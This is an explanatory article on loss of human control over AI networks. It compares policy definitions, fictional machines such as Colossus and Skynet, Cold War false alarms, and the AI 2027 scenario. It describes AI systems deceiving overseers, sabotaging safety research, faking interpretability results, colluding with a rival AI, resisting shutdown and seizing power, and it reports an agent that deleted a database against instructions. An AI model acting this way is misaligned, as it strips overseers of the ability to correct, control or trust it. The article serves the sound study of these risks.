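# Loss of human control over networks of AI systems

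## What does it mean to hold the controls of an AI network?

In AI safety and security policy, loss of human control over networks of AI systems means that many AI systems affect one another and the people responsible for them can no longer steer or stop the result. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who all helped found modern computing, raised versions of this worry in the mid-twentieth century, before such networks existed.

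### Models, agents and the people who run them

A model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts numbers called weights, often billions of them, until the program's output comes close to what its makers want. The weights are stored in files that can be copied, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Some developers guard their weights closely, while others publish them. A developer cannot recall a published, or open-weight, model because other people already have copies. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

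By itself, a model only turns input into output, such as a question into an answer. It becomes an AI agent when someone gives it a task and tools, such as a web browser, an email account or the means to run code. Ordinary software carries out each step the model proposes, feeds back the result and prompts the model for the next step. This can go on for many steps without a person approving each one.

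A network of AI systems is any set of agents or automated systems whose actions affect one another. Some networks are designed, such as when a company has one agent assign work to fifty others. A network can also form unplanned, such as when a supermarket's buying agent reacts to the prices a supplier's selling agent sets, and the selling agent reacts to the orders. Neither firm planned this network, and perhaps nobody can observe both agents.

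Several parties usually help run an agent. The developer trains the model, keeps the weights and decides which version to offer. A cloud provider rents out the computers, and a data centre operator maintains the building, power and cooling. The customer writes the task and gives the agent the passwords it needs. One company may fill several of these roles, but where they are separate, each party has a different means of control. The customer can revoke the passwords but has no access to the weights. The developer can withdraw the model but may know little about what the customer's agents have been doing with their tools. The cloud provider can shut off the machines without knowing what ran on them. A government may be a customer, a regulator or both.

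### What control requires

Much of the writing on loss of control never defines control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it in short as the "setting and getting of goals". In the paper's fuller definition, people are in control if they can set goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway, and can then reliably achieve them. So people do not control the sunrise, which happens whatever they do, or a lottery they happen to win once. Similarly, if a ministry's AI network has so far done what the ministry wanted, that does not yet show that the ministry is in control. The ministry may have been lucky, or the network might have done the same things regardless.

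Chin and colleagues argue that people need four things to get from a goal to a result. The paper takes most of these from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation that Wiener began in the 1940s. First, people must be able to set goals and change them later. Second, they need a working control loop, in which they sense what is happening, decide, intervene and then sense again. Third, they need enough capacity to deal with whatever happens in their surroundings. This includes speed, since a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will not keep a room warm, however large the boiler. Fourth, if the work passes through others with their own goals, those goals must fit the overall one well enough.

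A ship shows how any of these can fail while the rest hold. Imagine a loaded container ship on its way to Rotterdam.

- Its owner goes bankrupt at sea and nobody has the authority to give the captain a new destination. Engine, radar and rudder all work, and the ship steams on towards a port that will not take it.
- The owner is solvent, but the navigation display puts the ship two miles from where it really is. The crew steer with complete confidence towards a reef.
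- The display is right and everyone on the bridge can see the reef, but the rudder has jammed.
- Nothing has jammed. The lookout spots a fishing boat one kilometre ahead, and the ship needs three to stop.
- There was plenty of time, but the captain earns a bonus for arriving early and has cut inside the safe channel, which the owner never wanted.

A network of agents can fail in the same ways, but less visibly. An agency may find that no office has the authority to rewrite its agents' instructions. Supervisors may depend on progress reports that the agents themselves write, like the crew with the faulty display. Agents that trade messages many times a second can finish an exchange before anyone has read its first line. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what people could do from what they would do, calling the first intrinsic variety and the second effective variety ("variety" is the cybernetic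 word for capacity). An official may have the legal right to disconnect a network but never use it because hospitals have come to depend on the network.

People can control a network without approving every move it makes, just as a delivery company can get its parcels to the door on time while leaving the driving to the drivers. Chin and colleagues therefore treat control as relative to who holds it and at what level, so losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. Control can also be lost at the higher level while it holds at the lower one, which is the more difficult case for networks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from safety engineering that treats an organisation and its machines as one control structure. On this view, accidents happen when the structure no longer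 keeps the whole within safe limits, even if every component is working as its makers intended. For example, fifty agents can each obey their own user while together doing something that no user asked for.

It is less clear how far this theory applies to networks. Barrett and colleagues analyze a simple case with a single controller and leave systems of several agents for later work. Chin and colleagues also list the dynamics between many agents as a topic for further research. The conditions for control can easily be used as a checklist for networks, but nobody has explained how much control remains when hundreds of agents with different owners respond to one another.

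A deeper objection is that people never had control to lose, since some theorists hold that outsiders can't command a complex social system and can only disturb it and see what happens. Chin and colleagues answer that if people understand a system well enough to disturb it in ways that reliably bring about what they want, they have control in the sense that matters, even if it is imperfect. That seems right, but it makes the definition very wide. By this definition, a farmer who has a fine harvest but cannot cook already lacks some control, and Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. Anyone who wants to know whether a government has lost control of an AI network needs a narrower definition.

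### How the definitions differ

There are many narrower definitions, but they are hard to reconcile. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events from public sources, called the term "poorly defined to date". The disagreement has practical effects because lawmakers have begun to use the term. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, which include loss of control.

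*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a situation where human oversight does not adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines it as a situation where an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what follows. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by a large international group of experts, has a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition changed the last condition,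 so that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", wording that Gruetzemacher (2026) quotes and adopts in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. The new wording also covers events from which people do recover, but with severe losses.

The definitions differ on a real case from 2025, in which a coding agent wiped a company's live database after a user had explicitly told it to change nothing. Read literally, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers this case, because it refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the user plainly failed to direct the agent. The case does not count under either edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, because the user easily regained control. Whether it counts under RAND's definition depends on how much weight one gives to "potentially catastrophic". Under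 the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, the answer seems to depend on whether anyone could restore the data.

Definitions of loss of control also differ on whose control matters. The *International AI Safety Report* requires that a system be outside *anyone's* control, while the Institute for Security and Technology considers only the operator's control. If thieves take over a network and run it competently, the operator has lost control, but the stricter definition is not met because the thieves control the network.

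The definitions all describe a state in which people can no longer constrain, correct or stop an AI system whose actions they do not want. This can serve as a plain definition of loss of control, as long as we also specify how bad the state is and how hard it is to get out of.

### Degrees of loss

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale with those two questions as its axes. It was published by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive and other dangerous behaviour. The axes are severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. Together they define three degrees of loss of control.

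| Degree | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | An agent buys goods when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | Human extinction |

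The line between deviation and bounded loss lies at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. Stix and colleagues took the figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted it for inflation. The assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. Before setting the line, they reviewed 130 publications and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Eight were bounded losses and four ended in extinction. Because none was a deviation, they infer that mishaps like the deleted database are not loss of control proper, though some may be early signs of it.

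I would not rely heavily on that inference, because Stix and colleagues chose publications that discuss the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about the future of AI rarely discuss small accidents.

Stix and colleagues could not find separate figures for persistence, so they used the same economic estimate on both axes, which puts every scenario on a single diagonal. The chart therefore has no place for an event that does little damage but that nobody can stop. This is an unfortunate gap for networks, because agents that keep copying themselves from one rented computer to the next might do little economic damage for months, while the people trying to remove them would already have lost control in any ordinary sense. Stix and colleagues do allow that loss of control can happen so gradually that nobody can say when it occurred. Partly for that reason, other researchers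 grade warning signs as well as outcomes.

### Active and passive loss

Losses of control differ in cause as well as degree. In active loss of control, an AI system works against the people trying to direct or stop it, for example by hiding what it does or evading shutdown. In passive loss of control, no system works against anyone, but speed, complexity, dependence or competition leaves nobody able to direct the systems. Barrett and colleagues trace both terms to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and say that in the passive kind, people stop exercising meaningful oversight for one reason or another.

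Gruetzemacher makes nearly the same distinction, using the words "adversarial" and "accidental". The accidental cases include a society that has relied on AI for so long that it has lost the skills to do without it, agents that interact too fast for people to intervene, and agents whose automated competition for resources drains an electricity supply or a financial market before anyone can react. "Accidental" is slightly misleading for some of these cases, since a company that removes human checks because its rivals have done so is making a choice, as is the ministry that buys from it.

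Distinguishing active from passive loss is useful in practice because an adversary adapts to whatever people do against it, as Gruetzemacher points out, whereas an accidental spiral stops once someone breaks the connections that feed it. Either kind can be fast or slow, although people often picture active loss as a sudden revolt and passive loss as a slow decline. Trading agents could wreck a market in minutes without any ill intent, and a misaligned system, one acting on aims that its developers or users did not intend, could work against its overseers for years.

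### Three situations that look alike

"The government has lost control of its AI" can describe three quite different states of affairs.

In one situation, nobody has control of the agents. They keep operating, and no developer, customer or official can constrain or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report* refers to this situation.

In another, the wrong people have control. A foreign intelligence service or a faction inside the government has taken over the network, and the system does as it is told. Soldiers may well mean this by "loss of control". Stix and colleagues found US defence documents that use the phrase for an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon. A researcher and a general could therefore agree that loss of control is the chief danger, while the researcher worries about a machine that obeys nobody and the general about one that obeys the enemy.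 Theft of a model's weights complicates matters further, because the developer still runs its own copy and may not know that someone else is running another.

In the remaining situation, a government believes that it controls a network that a company in fact controls. For example, a department might sign a contract, write rules for how its agents should behave and have officials monitor them on a screen. The company keeps the weights and decides when to replace the model with a newer version that may behave differently. Its software also supplies the information on the screen. By the test of setting and getting goals, the department sets the goals but relies on the company for most of the work of achieving them. No machine has misbehaved and no one has stolen anything, and the arrangement looks exactly like government control as long as the department and the company want the same outcome.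 The officials would learn otherwise the first time they gave an order that the company was unwilling to carry out.

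## How does fiction picture a state that loses control of its machines?

Novelists and film-makers described leaders discovering that they had lost control of their machines decades before any government bought an AI system. In *Colossus* (1966), by the British writer and former naval officer D. F. Jones, the President of a future United States hands the country's nuclear missiles to a computer, and learns what he has done when the computer refuses an order. Joseph Sargent filmed the novel as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). The story follows a series of government decisions, most of which seem sensible at the time. At each one, the reader can compare what the leaders think they control with what they actually control.

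### The sealed machine

Charles Forbin, the scientist in charge, designs Colossus to recognise a nuclear attack and respond without anyone's permission. In the film, the computer sits under the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor and defences. Once it is running, "no human being can touch Colossus" (a line from the novel quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1967), not even the people who built it. The film's President proudly tells the world that the machine feels no fear, hate or envy, and that it cannot act unless there is a threat.

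The president believes that he has settled the country's defence policy in advance and that Colossus will carry it out faster and more calmly than he could. That would be true only if Colossus meant the same thing by "threat" as he does. In fact, he has kept little more than a keyboard for his staff to type requests. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a study of the film's technology, points out that Colossus can launch the missiles but cannot aim them. Government crews still have to set the targets and service the warheads, though nobody thinks about this much at this stage.

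In the novel, the President is eager to switch the machine on and Forbin has misgivings, according to *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019). In the film, Forbin is as confident as the President and assures the public that Colossus cannot have an original thought. So the novel is partly about a politician who ignores an expert, while in the film the expert is wrong too.

Sci-fi Interfaces finds most of the film believable, but not the idea that engineers would build a machine nobody can unplug. But there is a military reason to build one. A spy could use any switch the President can reach, and an enemy who knew about the switch might gamble on reaching it first. Forbin's team therefore closes off every way of stopping Colossus from outside, so their own government can't stop it when it later needs to.

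### From the link to the broadcast

Soon after it starts work, Colossus reports that there is another system, a Soviet defence computer called Guardian. The CIA had seen signs of a large project but did not know what it was. American officials are pleased that their machine has outdone their spies, although they have just learned that their supposed lead of several years does not exist. Forbin cannot explain how Colossus found out, and says the machine may be built better than he thought.

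Colossus then asks for a line to Guardian. In the film, Forbin at first suspects a prank, because nobody programmed the machine to ask for anything. He refuses and tells it not to repeat the request. After half an hour of silence, his staff conclude that they are still in charge, though a machine that was willing to wait would have stayed as silent as an obedient one. The President then grants the request anyway, because he thinks he can use Colossus to spy on the Soviet Union and find out what Guardian can do. He has his staff watch for secrets crossing the line.

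The two computers start with multiplication tables and reach calculus in under an hour. They go on to physics that no human has worked out, and then to a language that only they can read. The scientists have a printout of the exchange but cannot follow it, so they can control the conversation only by ending it. The essay *Colossus*, hosted by the University of Southern California, notes that the film came out a few months after researchers made the first connection between computers on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Few viewers would have seen two computers exchange anything. In one ending of the AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, American and Chinese systems reach an agreement in much the same way.

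Both leaders now fear that the machines are trading military secrets, and they order their staff to cut the line. The line goes dead, but neither leader has considered how the machines might respond. Colossus and Guardian demand the line back, and when the leaders refuse, each fires a missile at the other's country. In the film, the Americans reconnect in time for Colossus to shoot down the missile heading for Texas. The Soviet engineers are also trying to reconnect, as Sci-fi Interfaces points out, but they take too long, and the American missile destroys an oil complex and a nearby town. In the novel, the computers intercept both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands. The leaders could still cut the line after this, but they no longer dare to, so Chin and colleagues would say that they have kept their intrinsic variety but lost their effective variety.

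The film's two governments then lie about what happened. Washington blames a missile test that went wrong and credits Colossus with stopping it, while Moscow blames a meteorite. The leaders now know they are not in control, but their lies have given their citizens a new reason to trust the machine.

In most accounts, the computers then merge. TCM's *The Forbin Project*, a reference page on the film, describes them as working together, and Sci-fi Interfaces says they take the joint name Unity. The University of Southern California essay says instead that Colossus destroys Guardian. In either case, each government had unknowingly relied on the other side's machine to oppose its own, and that opposition is now gone.

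The merged machine cannot act physically, so people install its cameras, build it a voice and carry out its sentences. When it orders the death of Guardian's designer, Dr. Kuprin, Soviet agents kill him because it will otherwise destroy Moscow. The chain of command still works, but the orders now start with the machine. Forbin lives under constant surveillance. According to SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones*, in the novel he displaces the politicians as the link between Colossus and humanity and comes to hate the role.

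Forbin finally realizes that because crews still service the warheads, they can secretly replace the triggers with dummies. This would take three years, but then Colossus orders both governments to re-aim their missiles at the countries it does not yet control, which gives the crews an excuse to open up every missile at once. Colossus does depend on the crews, as the leaders believe, but it has noticed the plan. The plotters in the film even discuss it in a room full of telephones that Colossus can listen to, while those in the novel are more careful and use couriers.

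Colossus lets the sabotage go on until it is ready to punish someone publicly. In the film, it has two technicians executed for trying to overload it, then addresses the whole world. It offers people a choice between peace under its rule and death, promises to end famine and disease, and says that people will lose only "the emotion of pride". During the broadcast, it detonates warheads in their silos in both countries as punishment for the sabotage. In the novel, Colossus announces its rule before the retaliation that destroys Los Angeles. Most of humanity learns from the announcement that its governments had lost control some time before. Colossus also orders the construction of a larger successor, which requires removing the inhabitants of the Isle of Wight in the novel and of Crete in the film.

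Critics disagree about whether Colossus wants anything for itself. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* says that it "develops ambitions of its own", while according to Sci-fi Interfaces it simply pursues its makers' goal of preventing war. The broadcast fits the second reading better. Colossus justifies the killings as a way to prevent millions of later deaths, and its rule follows from its task if one takes the task literally and ignores everything else people care about. But its plan to extend itself into more machines devoted to truth and knowledge goes well beyond missile defence.

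Jones's two sequels complicate the warning. By the start of *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), as Dellinger recounts, some people worship the machine. A resistance group uses instructions from Mars to wipe its memory, then discovers that Colossus had been preparing to defend the Earth against the Martians. In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the same people have to get it working again. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jones, D F* criticizes the sequels for diluting the first book's warning. The Martians do weaken it, but the sequels also raise a problem missing from the first book, which is that people may need the work a machine does by the time they are able to switch it off.

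### Other machines, other ways of losing control

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them air, food, music and conversation. Nobody alive understands the whole of it. A Central Committee announces each change, but Forster remarks that it no more causes these changes than kings caused the wars of earlier times. Then the music starts to jar and the bathwater to smell. People complain, get used to each defect, and eventually learn that the apparatus that repairs the Machine is itself broken. When the Machine stops, they die. Nobody in the story looks for a way to turn it off, because they need it to live. In Fierce Network's *Where is your AI off switch now?*, the communications analyst Stephen Saunders also reads *Colossus* as a story about systems that people depend on too much to turn off. That describes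 Forster's story much better than Jones's first novel, where the leaders give in because Colossus controls the missiles.

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), computers called the Machines plan the world economy. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, has noticed small errors, such as a steel company producing too much and a canal falling behind schedule. When he asks the Machines why, they reply that the matter admits of no explanation. Byerley suspects sabotage by a movement that opposes the Machines, and he wants to ban it. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that there are no errors. The Machines allow for managers who ignore their advice, and they arrange small losses to ease their opponents out of important jobs. They exist to protect humanity from harm, so they keep this secret because the truth would hurt people's pride. Byerley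 holds the highest office in the world but cannot change what the Machines are doing, which Calvin thinks is wonderful. The story is probably the purest case in fiction of a government that wrongly believes it is in command, because Byerley would never have found out without Calvin.

In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", from the mid-1960s, people lose control of a network without anyone deciding to give it power. Engineers use satellites to join the world's telephone exchanges into a single network, and soon afterwards every telephone on Earth rings at once. Over lunch, telephone engineers work out that the network now has about as many switches as a brain has nerve cells, and that the ringing was its first cry. Like a baby, it looks for food, in the form of electricity, and for things to play with. By the time the engineers think of shutting down the satellites, it is too late.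 The story has not held up as a prediction, since real networks long ago passed the size Clarke had in mind and none of them became conscious. Its account of how the network came about is more realistic, because many people each made a reasonable connection and nobody was responsible for the whole.

In James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), scientists try to find out in advance whether they could switch off TITAN, the network that helps run the Earth. They worry after an accident on the Moon, where a computer asked to clear a ridge quickly bombarded it from a distance and almost killed the surveyors nearby. To test the danger, they install a smaller system on a space station called Janus and try to turn it off. According to an extract from the publisher, Baen, people can let TITAN grow if nothing the smaller system does can prevent its deactivation, but not if it devises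 an "unpullable plug".

The scientists realise they would learn nothing from a simple test, because a machine that had never faced a threat would just shut down when someone flicked the switch. They therefore give the system a drive to survive and attack it in stages so that it can learn. It learns far more quickly than they expected, and people die before it recognises them as thinking beings and stops fighting. The scientists themselves put in the drive whose danger they are trying to measure, so the experiment can show how hard such a machine would be to stop, but not whether TITAN would ever become one. AI theorists have since argued that a machine might resist being switched off even if nobody gave it such a drive. Janus also leaves out Forster's difficulty, since nobody on Earth needs the station to keep running.

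*WarGames* (1983), directed by John Badham, opens with a surprise drill in which 22 per cent of missile officers fail to turn their launch keys. The Pentagon treats this as a fault and replaces the officers, who might have refused to fire, with a computer called the WOPR. Officials promise that the President will still give the order. A teenager dials into the WOPR, mistakes it for a games company's computer and starts a game of nuclear war. The WOPR then shows a false Soviet attack on the screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command. A general holds back until bases shown as destroyed answer the telephone. The WOPR has no grudge against anyone, but it starts searching for the launch codes so that it can finish the game. The general wants to disconnect it, but an adviser warns that the missile silos would treat the silence as a sign that an enemy had destroyed NORAD, and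 would launch. The WOPR gives up only after it plays noughts and crosses against itself and learns that neither side can win.

Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films, is the best-known fictional machine that escapes a state's control. The first film (1984) explains it in only a few lines, but *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) gives the order of events. The US government puts Skynet in charge of its strategic forces, and Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware. When its alarmed operators try to turn it off, it fires missiles at Russia so that Russia will fire back and kill its enemies in the United States. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the military gives Skynet control of its networks to fight a computer virus, which turns out to be part of Skynet. The heroes look for Skynet's central computer, but Skynet is software running on machines all over the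 world, so there is no switch to turn it off.

### How the stories compare

| Story | Who gave the machine its power? | When do people learn the truth? | Is there a switch? | Does it want anything of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Machine Stops" | Everyone, over generations | As it breaks down | Turning it off would kill its users | No sign of it |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Governments, to plan the economy | Two people work it out and the public never does | People can ignore its advice, but it allows for that | Only humanity's good, as designed |
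| "Dial F for Frankenstein" | Nobody; engineers joined up the exchanges | Within a day or so | Yes, but the engineers think of it too late | Food and play, like a baby |
| *Colossus* | Two governments, for defence | Leaders when it fires, the public at the broadcast | None, by design | Disputed; mostly the peace it was built to keep |
| *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* | Scientists, for a test | During the test | The test is meant to find out | Survival, because the scientists put it in |
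| *WarGames* | The military, to replace hesitant officers | Just before a launch | Yes, but using it would start a war | To finish its game |
| *Terminator* films | The US government, for defence | When it becomes self-aware, or later | Using it starts the war; the third film has none | Survival |

In five of the seven stories, people with authority deliberately give the machine its power, usually because it is faster or more reliable than the people it replaces. Few of the machines rebel as Skynet does. Most do the job they were given, or something close to it. The danger comes from how much they are allowed to do and how badly their instructions describe what people wanted.

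The stories are less useful for judging when people would find out. A film needs a scene in which everyone learns the truth, so the machine fires a missile or makes a speech, and nobody can then doubt who is in control. Forster's and Asimov's stories have no such scene. In Forster's, people complain about the Machine for a long time before any of them understand what the complaints mean as a whole. In Asimov's, the public never finds out, and its leader is about to ban the wrong people.

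The off switch fails for a different reason in almost every story, so a government that fixed one of these problems would still have the others. The US government in *Colossus* could have insisted on a way to unplug its machine, but the general in *WarGames* had a way to unplug his, and using it would not have helped.

### What people still decided

The Cold War governments that inspired several of these stories did depend on computers for warning of an attack. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A simulated attack from a training exercise had entered the live warning system by mistake. Fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the President would command a nuclear war, without him aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found that none had detected anything, and called off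 the alert within minutes. *WarGames*, in which NORAD's screens show a game as a real attack, came out less than four years later.

In June 1980, it happened again for a different reason. A 46-cent computer chip failed, and the displays began to show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers stood them down after noticing that the numbers made no sense and that the sensors had detected nothing. The same fault caused another alert three days later.

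In these incidents, computers determined what every commander saw, and people decided whether to believe it. The computers also could not launch anything, since only the President could order that. Colossus removes both safeguards. In 1979 and 1980, the few minutes before missiles would land were long enough to telephone a radar station, though Colossus's designers would have said that people are too slow to be useful in that time.

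Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had less evidence to work with on 26 September 1983. He was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to report to his superiors, who would advise the Soviet leadership. He told them it was a false alarm before he could be sure. He reasoned that an American first strike would hardly consist of five missiles, and the ground radars had not confirmed any of them. He was also an engineer who knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. He later said he had thought the odds were about even. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

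Sci-fi Interfaces names Petrov among the reasons the world got through the Cold War without needing a Colossus. That is fair, but his case doesn't prove that having a person in the loop is enough. His instructions were to pass on the computer's output, and a more obedient officer on the same shift would have followed them.

The Soviet Union came closest to building a Colossus with Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they could order a response, and Perimeter was meant to ensure that the response would come anyway. By the best-known accounts, the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. It would then monitor light, radiation, ground tremors and other signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and check whether the lines to the military high command still worked. If there had been explosions and the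 lines were dead, the authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

Accounts differ on how much of Perimeter was automatic. The American press has often called it a doomsday machine that could fire without human involvement. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, said that the designers considered a fully automatic version but rejected it, and that the officers in the bunker made the final decision. He also argued that Perimeter made the world safer, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait when the screens showed an attack, instead of launching at once for fear of losing the chance. On his account, the machine gives people more time to decide, which is the opposite of the reasoning behind Colossus.

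If Yarynich was right, people kept two decisions that Jones's President gave away. The leaders chose when to turn the system on, and the officers chose whether to fire. But the officers would have known only that the sensors reported explosions and that nobody above them was answering. Petrov could at least compare his satellites with radars and telephone his superiors.

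## What can an invented scenario or a crisis exercise show?

To prepare for an event that has never happened, people have to imagine it. They can write scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how events might unfold, or run crisis exercises, in which players act as officials and decide how to respond. Either can expose a gap in a plan, even if nobody knows how likely the imagined events are. In the film *WarGames*, for example, disconnecting the computer would have launched the missiles. If a real plan had that flaw, one scenario would be enough to reveal it.

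A scenario can also show that a chain of events is coherent, meaning that each step could follow from the one before without anyone acting absurdly. This doesn't show that the chain is likely, but people easily confuse the two because the details that make a chain coherent also make it feel likely.

### Why detail makes a story convincing

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, complained that more than half the time he brought up the subject, people replied with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thought they treated the films as history rather than prophecy, asking whether a clever machine hadn't already led to nuclear war, as if the war had happened on another planet. He once caught himself doing the same. Someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that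 linking brains to computers would not add much intelligence, and he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware.

His main objection is that a story can't express uncertainty. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 45%, or admit to not knowing, but a novelist has to pick one. Storytellers also choose what is entertaining, which is why films show heroes fighting off robots and hardly ever show humanity dying out without warning. Once a film has framed the discussion, people argue about whether the future will resemble it and skip the harder work of deciding which possibilities deserve attention.

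Professional forecasters have a related weakness. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations, and their average was 0.47%. The second estimate should not be higher, because any year with both events is also a year with the suspension. The paper calls this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives people a reason for the break in relations, so they naturally ask how likely a break would be if Russia invaded, and the high answer raises their estimate of the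 two events together.

The effect grows with the length of the story. Suppose a scenario has five steps:

1. A company trains a misaligned AI system.
2. Its overseers keep using it.
3. Officials come to trust its successor.
4. The successor makes a deal with a foreign rival's system.
5. Both governments accept the deal.

Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Because the chances multiply, the probability that the story has come true so far falls from 80% after the first step to about 64%, 51%, 41% and finally 33%. Yet the story becomes more convincing as it goes on, because each step explains the next, and a reader who found every step plausible may feel quite sure of the ending.

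The 33% is the chance of this particular chain, and people could lose control in other ways. Tversky and Kahneman point out that judging by scenarios also leads people to underestimate the chance of outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. If a safeguard could fail in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one failure is about 40%. That is higher than the chance of the five-step chain, though perhaps none of the ten failures would make a compelling story. Finding one scenario far-fetched is therefore not enough reason to think the overall risk is low.

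People make fewer of these mistakes when they count cases. In one study, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When the researchers asked for the number of men out of 100, the error rate fell to 25%, and to 11% when the students also estimated how many men were over 55. Readers of a scenario can do something similar by estimating a number for each step before they judge the whole scenario.

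### How officials come to trust Agent-5

The best-known recent scenario of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and his co-authors wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they threw out their drafts and started over many times.

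In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4, a system that does AI research better than any human, is secretly sabotaging the research meant to keep it honest. Someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The White House responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain and setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. It announces that OpenBrain was out of control but now has proper oversight.

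The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, and OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear without solving the problem. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, with the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

From then on, the committee's evidence comes from the system it is supposed to oversee. Agent-5 hides whatever would alarm the members and supplies what would reassure them, including a tool that appears to read the thoughts of AI models and falsely finds them harmless. OpenBrain still has three older models monitoring Agent-5, but two are not capable enough to understand it and the third, Agent-4, is cooperating with it. The members give Agent-5 more autonomy for understandable reasons. They decided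 earlier that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is close behind.

In the scenario, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5 directly by December, and most of them spend hours a day with it. It mostly follows the rules, because people could still shut it down. By the middle of 2028, officials almost always accept its recommendations.

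The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, recognizes what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. Their aims differ somewhat, but the two agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese systems make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries arm themselves rapidly. In 2029, the two systems propose that both governments retire their AI and adopt a joint successor, Consensus-1, supposedly built to care about the success of both countries. International monitors watch the replacement. Consensus-1 actually serves a compromise between the aims of the two AI systems. With no rival left, it kills almost everyone in the middle of 2030.

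The story coherently describes a problem that matters for real governments. An oversight body can work hard and still learn nothing if it relies on the system it oversees for its tools, explanations and test results. That problem would exist in any year and with a much less capable system than Agent-5. It is harder to judge whether a machine could manage so many suspicious people for so long, and the story assumes that Agent-5 has the skill to do it.

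In the scenario's other ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the links between the copies of Agent-4 and questions them separately. The copies contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Both endings follow from roughly the same premises, so the scenario gives no reason to expect one over the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues also think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4, in which case there would have been no vote.

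### What the authors revised and what critics dispute

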